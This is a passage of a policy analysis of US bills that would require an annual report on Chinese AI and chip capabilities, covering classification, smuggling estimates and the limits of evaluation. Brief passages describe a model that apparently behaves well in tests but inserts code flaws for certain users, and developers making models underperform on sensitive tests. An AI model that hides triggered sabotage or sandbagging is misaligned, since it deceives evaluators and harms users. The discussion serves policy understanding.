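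The bill requires the unclassified part of the report to cover the production figure, the forecast, and the spread of Chinese AI technology to other countries. The U.S. Senate version, unlike the House version, makes all three subject to the protection of classified information and of sources and methods. This exception is reasonable in principle, since an exact count of Huawei's chips might come from someone inside Huawei, but it could defeat the requirement. In 2017, the American command in Kabul withheld most of its data on Afghan forces by reinterpreting its classification guide. Under the Senate bill, Commerce could withhold information in a similar way without even listing what it had left out.

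Nothing on that short list concerns what Chinese models can do. Neither bill requires the authors to publish the report, which matters a good deal if the report is meant to inform the public. A general 2022 law on posting mandated reports online may fill that gap.

The bill requires the report to compare Chinese statistics, where applicable, with those of the United States and partner countries. Section 1202 doesn't require this comparison in the China military report. A reader who learns that China made 200,000 chips in a year needs to know how many the United States and its partners made, and how powerful they were.

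Under the Senate version, the Secretaries would also brief the committees within 90 days of each report, in both classified and unclassified form. Members could ask why a number had changed, which the report doesn't have to explain. But the answers might not reach the public or the staff who work on the next year's report.

The requirement would end after four editions. This would keep it from remaining in law after everyone had stopped using it, as the requirement for the Militarily Critical Technologies List did. But four editions make a short series, especially if the method keeps changing, as it did in the four national critical technologies reports of the 1990s.

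SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, handles aging definitions differently. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature. The legislature can ignore the advice, but the department must still consider whether the threshold makes sense.

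The China AI bill has no such review and doesn't define "advanced" AI, so it has no threshold that could go out of date, but its scope could change without notice. The Secretaries might assess 20 models one year and five the next, and readers could mistake the difference for a change in China. Under Harrigan's amendment, the Pentagon would maintain its own definitions of different levels of highly advanced AI, which it could update quickly but would keep internal.

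### The case for a public baseline

Three months before Moylan introduced his bill, *America Needs a “China Tech Power Report”* (Kakutani, 2025) proposed a similar report that would also cover quantum technology and biotechnology. Kakutani, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the two sides of the export control debate seem to be working from different facts. He argues that an annual public report would give them a common baseline, as he thinks the China military report does.

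Kakutani's best example is chip smuggling. Some former officials estimated that China had smuggled in 25,000 banned Nvidia chips. Think tank estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. If 25,000 is right, the controls have mostly worked, while several hundred thousand would mean that smugglers were evading them on a large scale. Kakutani also points out that private companies make many of the important decisions and their managers can't read classified intelligence, which is a strong argument for an unclassified report.

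FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025) endorses the House bill on similar grounds. The group, which advocates tough policies toward China, argues that officials now make important decisions about export controls without adequate information. It wants Congress and the executive branch to share one understanding of how China compares with the United States. The Senate sponsors also emphasize espionage. Husted said that their bill and the three others in its package would "strengthen our understanding" of China's actions and protect American companies, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

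The China military report provides some support for this case. Outside researchers have broadly accepted the Pentagon's totals for Chinese warheads, so an official number can serve as the starting point for a debate, though it doesn't always settle it, as Schneider and Korda's disagreement over missile launchers showed.

Several of the estimates that Kakutani cites measure different things. A senior Commerce official put Huawei's production at 200,000 AI chips in 2025. A RAND researcher estimated that nearly 3 million chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC had probably ended up with Huawei in violation of export controls. The Pentagon's 2025 report puts the number of components from TSMC at about two million. The first figure is one year's production and the larger ones are a stock obtained from abroad, so all sides could agree on the first and still disagree about the second. A baseline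 would help most if it explained such differences, but the bill doesn't require it to.

Agreeing on the numbers would not settle whether export controls work, either. If everyone accepted that Huawei made 200,000 chips, supporters of the controls would argue that it would otherwise have made far more, and critics would reply that it made that many despite the controls. A chip count can't resolve this because it doesn't show how many chips Huawei would have made without the controls.

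The choice of author is a more serious weakness. The bill would have the Commerce Department assess the effectiveness of chip export controls, most of which it administers. It would be reporting on its own performance, as the Pentagon did in its early reports on Afghanistan. The official who gave the figure of 200,000 chips presented it as a result of the controls the department enforces. The number may be right, but a skeptic would want to see how Commerce reached it. Adding the Secretary of State as a coauthor doesn't help much, since both secretaries serve the same president.

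### The objections

The bill seems to have attracted little published criticism, but older reports suggest several objections. The most familiar is that officials will supply every required item without telling Congress much. The bill requires the minimum feature size, throughput and defect rate for 14 categories of chipmaking equipment, and it names five companies, so a complete answer could take 210 figures. Some would be meaningless, because minimum feature size describes lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon, but not environmental control systems, which the bill also lists. The required chip specifications include both "power efficiency" and "energy efficiency", which usually mean the same thing.

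The bill sets priorities for the report, but they include anything critical to AI supply chains and anything likely to be "foundational" to future systems, so they cover most of the checklist.

Another objection is that technical measures written into law go out of date, as has already happened with this proposal. The House version requires Commerce to report the "smallest half-pitch" of ordinary memory chips, roughly half the spacing between repeated features. Nine months later, the Senate version replaced this with the area of a memory cell and the density of the chip, which are probably better for comparing manufacturers with different designs. If Congress had passed the House version at once, Commerce would have had to report the old measure until Congress amended the law. The bill uses broader wording in most places, so Commerce is more likely to waste effort on outdated items than to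 miss something new.

The report would also take up the time of scarce experts. The Commerce staff who know most about chip smuggling are probably the ones trying to stop it, and the people who can test Chinese models already have other models to test. The Senate's instruction to use existing government work should help. One more report is a small burden, but Congress seldom orders just one. In July 2026, the House added nearly 300 amendments to its defense bill in five batches, all by voice vote. Dozens of them call for reports, including one on LED lighting aboard Navy ships and one on military campgrounds.

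The strongest objection to an annual AI report is that AI changes too quickly. If METR's measure of task length kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than fivefold between annual editions. A report that took nine months to write and clear, as the China military report often does, would describe models that companies had already replaced.

This applies mainly to the components on models and applications. Annual figures on chip factories remain useful because factories take years to build and their capacity changes slowly. Commerce could also publish tests of new models between editions, as its AI center already does. The bill allows this but doesn't require it.

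### Where the comparison with military reports breaks down

In one respect, an AI report should be much easier to write than the China military report, because assessors can run open-weight Chinese models themselves. They can also retest old models, whereas they can't go back and inspect the Chinese navy of 2020. If someone invents a better test in 2029, assessors can run it on open-weight models from 2026, correct the record, and extend the series backward.

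Even testers who have a copy of a model can miss some of its behavior, however. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that the behavior and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a model might write sound code in every test but insert a flaw when a request appears to come from a particular kind of user. Testers would have to guess what triggers the behavior. Direct testing is therefore a better guide to what a model can do than to what it might do in rare circumstances.

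Assessors also can't download a model that its developer has kept private. The bill's drafters saw this problem, since they told the Secretaries to give priority to important systems "not yet deployed or publicly disclosed". Assessors would have to rely on intelligence about those systems, much as the Pentagon does for submarines. Analysts can use satellite images of a data center and its power supply to estimate how much computing it could do, but the images can't show how good the resulting model is, just as they couldn't show the strength of the laser at Sary Shagan.

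Private models also complicate the comparison with the United States. If Chinese companies release their best models immediately while American companies hold theirs back for six months, comparing only public models would understate the American lead by about six months. The bill calls for a comparison with the "most advanced" American models but doesn't make clear whether that includes private ones.

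Developers can also train their models for the tests, which lets them influence the measurement in a way that shipbuilders can't. A company looking for customers wants a high score, but one that fears new export controls might try to make its model do badly on the most sensitive tests. Assessors can limit this by keeping their questions secret, but then outsiders can't fully check the results.

Much of the information the report needs is held by American companies, which know how many chips they have sold, who rents their computers and how their own best models perform. Congress could make these companies disclose such facts, though it can't make Beijing disclose the size of its arsenal. Neither version of the bill requires the companies to do so. The authors "may consult" private industry, but a company could decline or choose what to share. Companies may also have a stake in what the report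 concludes. Kakutani notes that Nvidia's chief executive said the Chinese military wasn't using the company's chips, while outside researchers had found them in Chinese military contracts.

Publishing facts about AI can create risks that publishing a warhead count doesn't. If the government reported that a certain free model was unusually good at finding ways into computer networks, criminals would know which one to download, whereas knowing that China has 600 warheads doesn't help anyone build one. The bill also requires the authors to describe smuggling routes and identify loopholes in export controls. Both would go in the unclassified part unless the authors moved them to the annex.

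Withholding such findings can also do harm. The report would have to cover whether following an open-weight developer's setup instructions creates a security risk. If it does, the companies already running the model need to know, and most of them could not read a classified annex.
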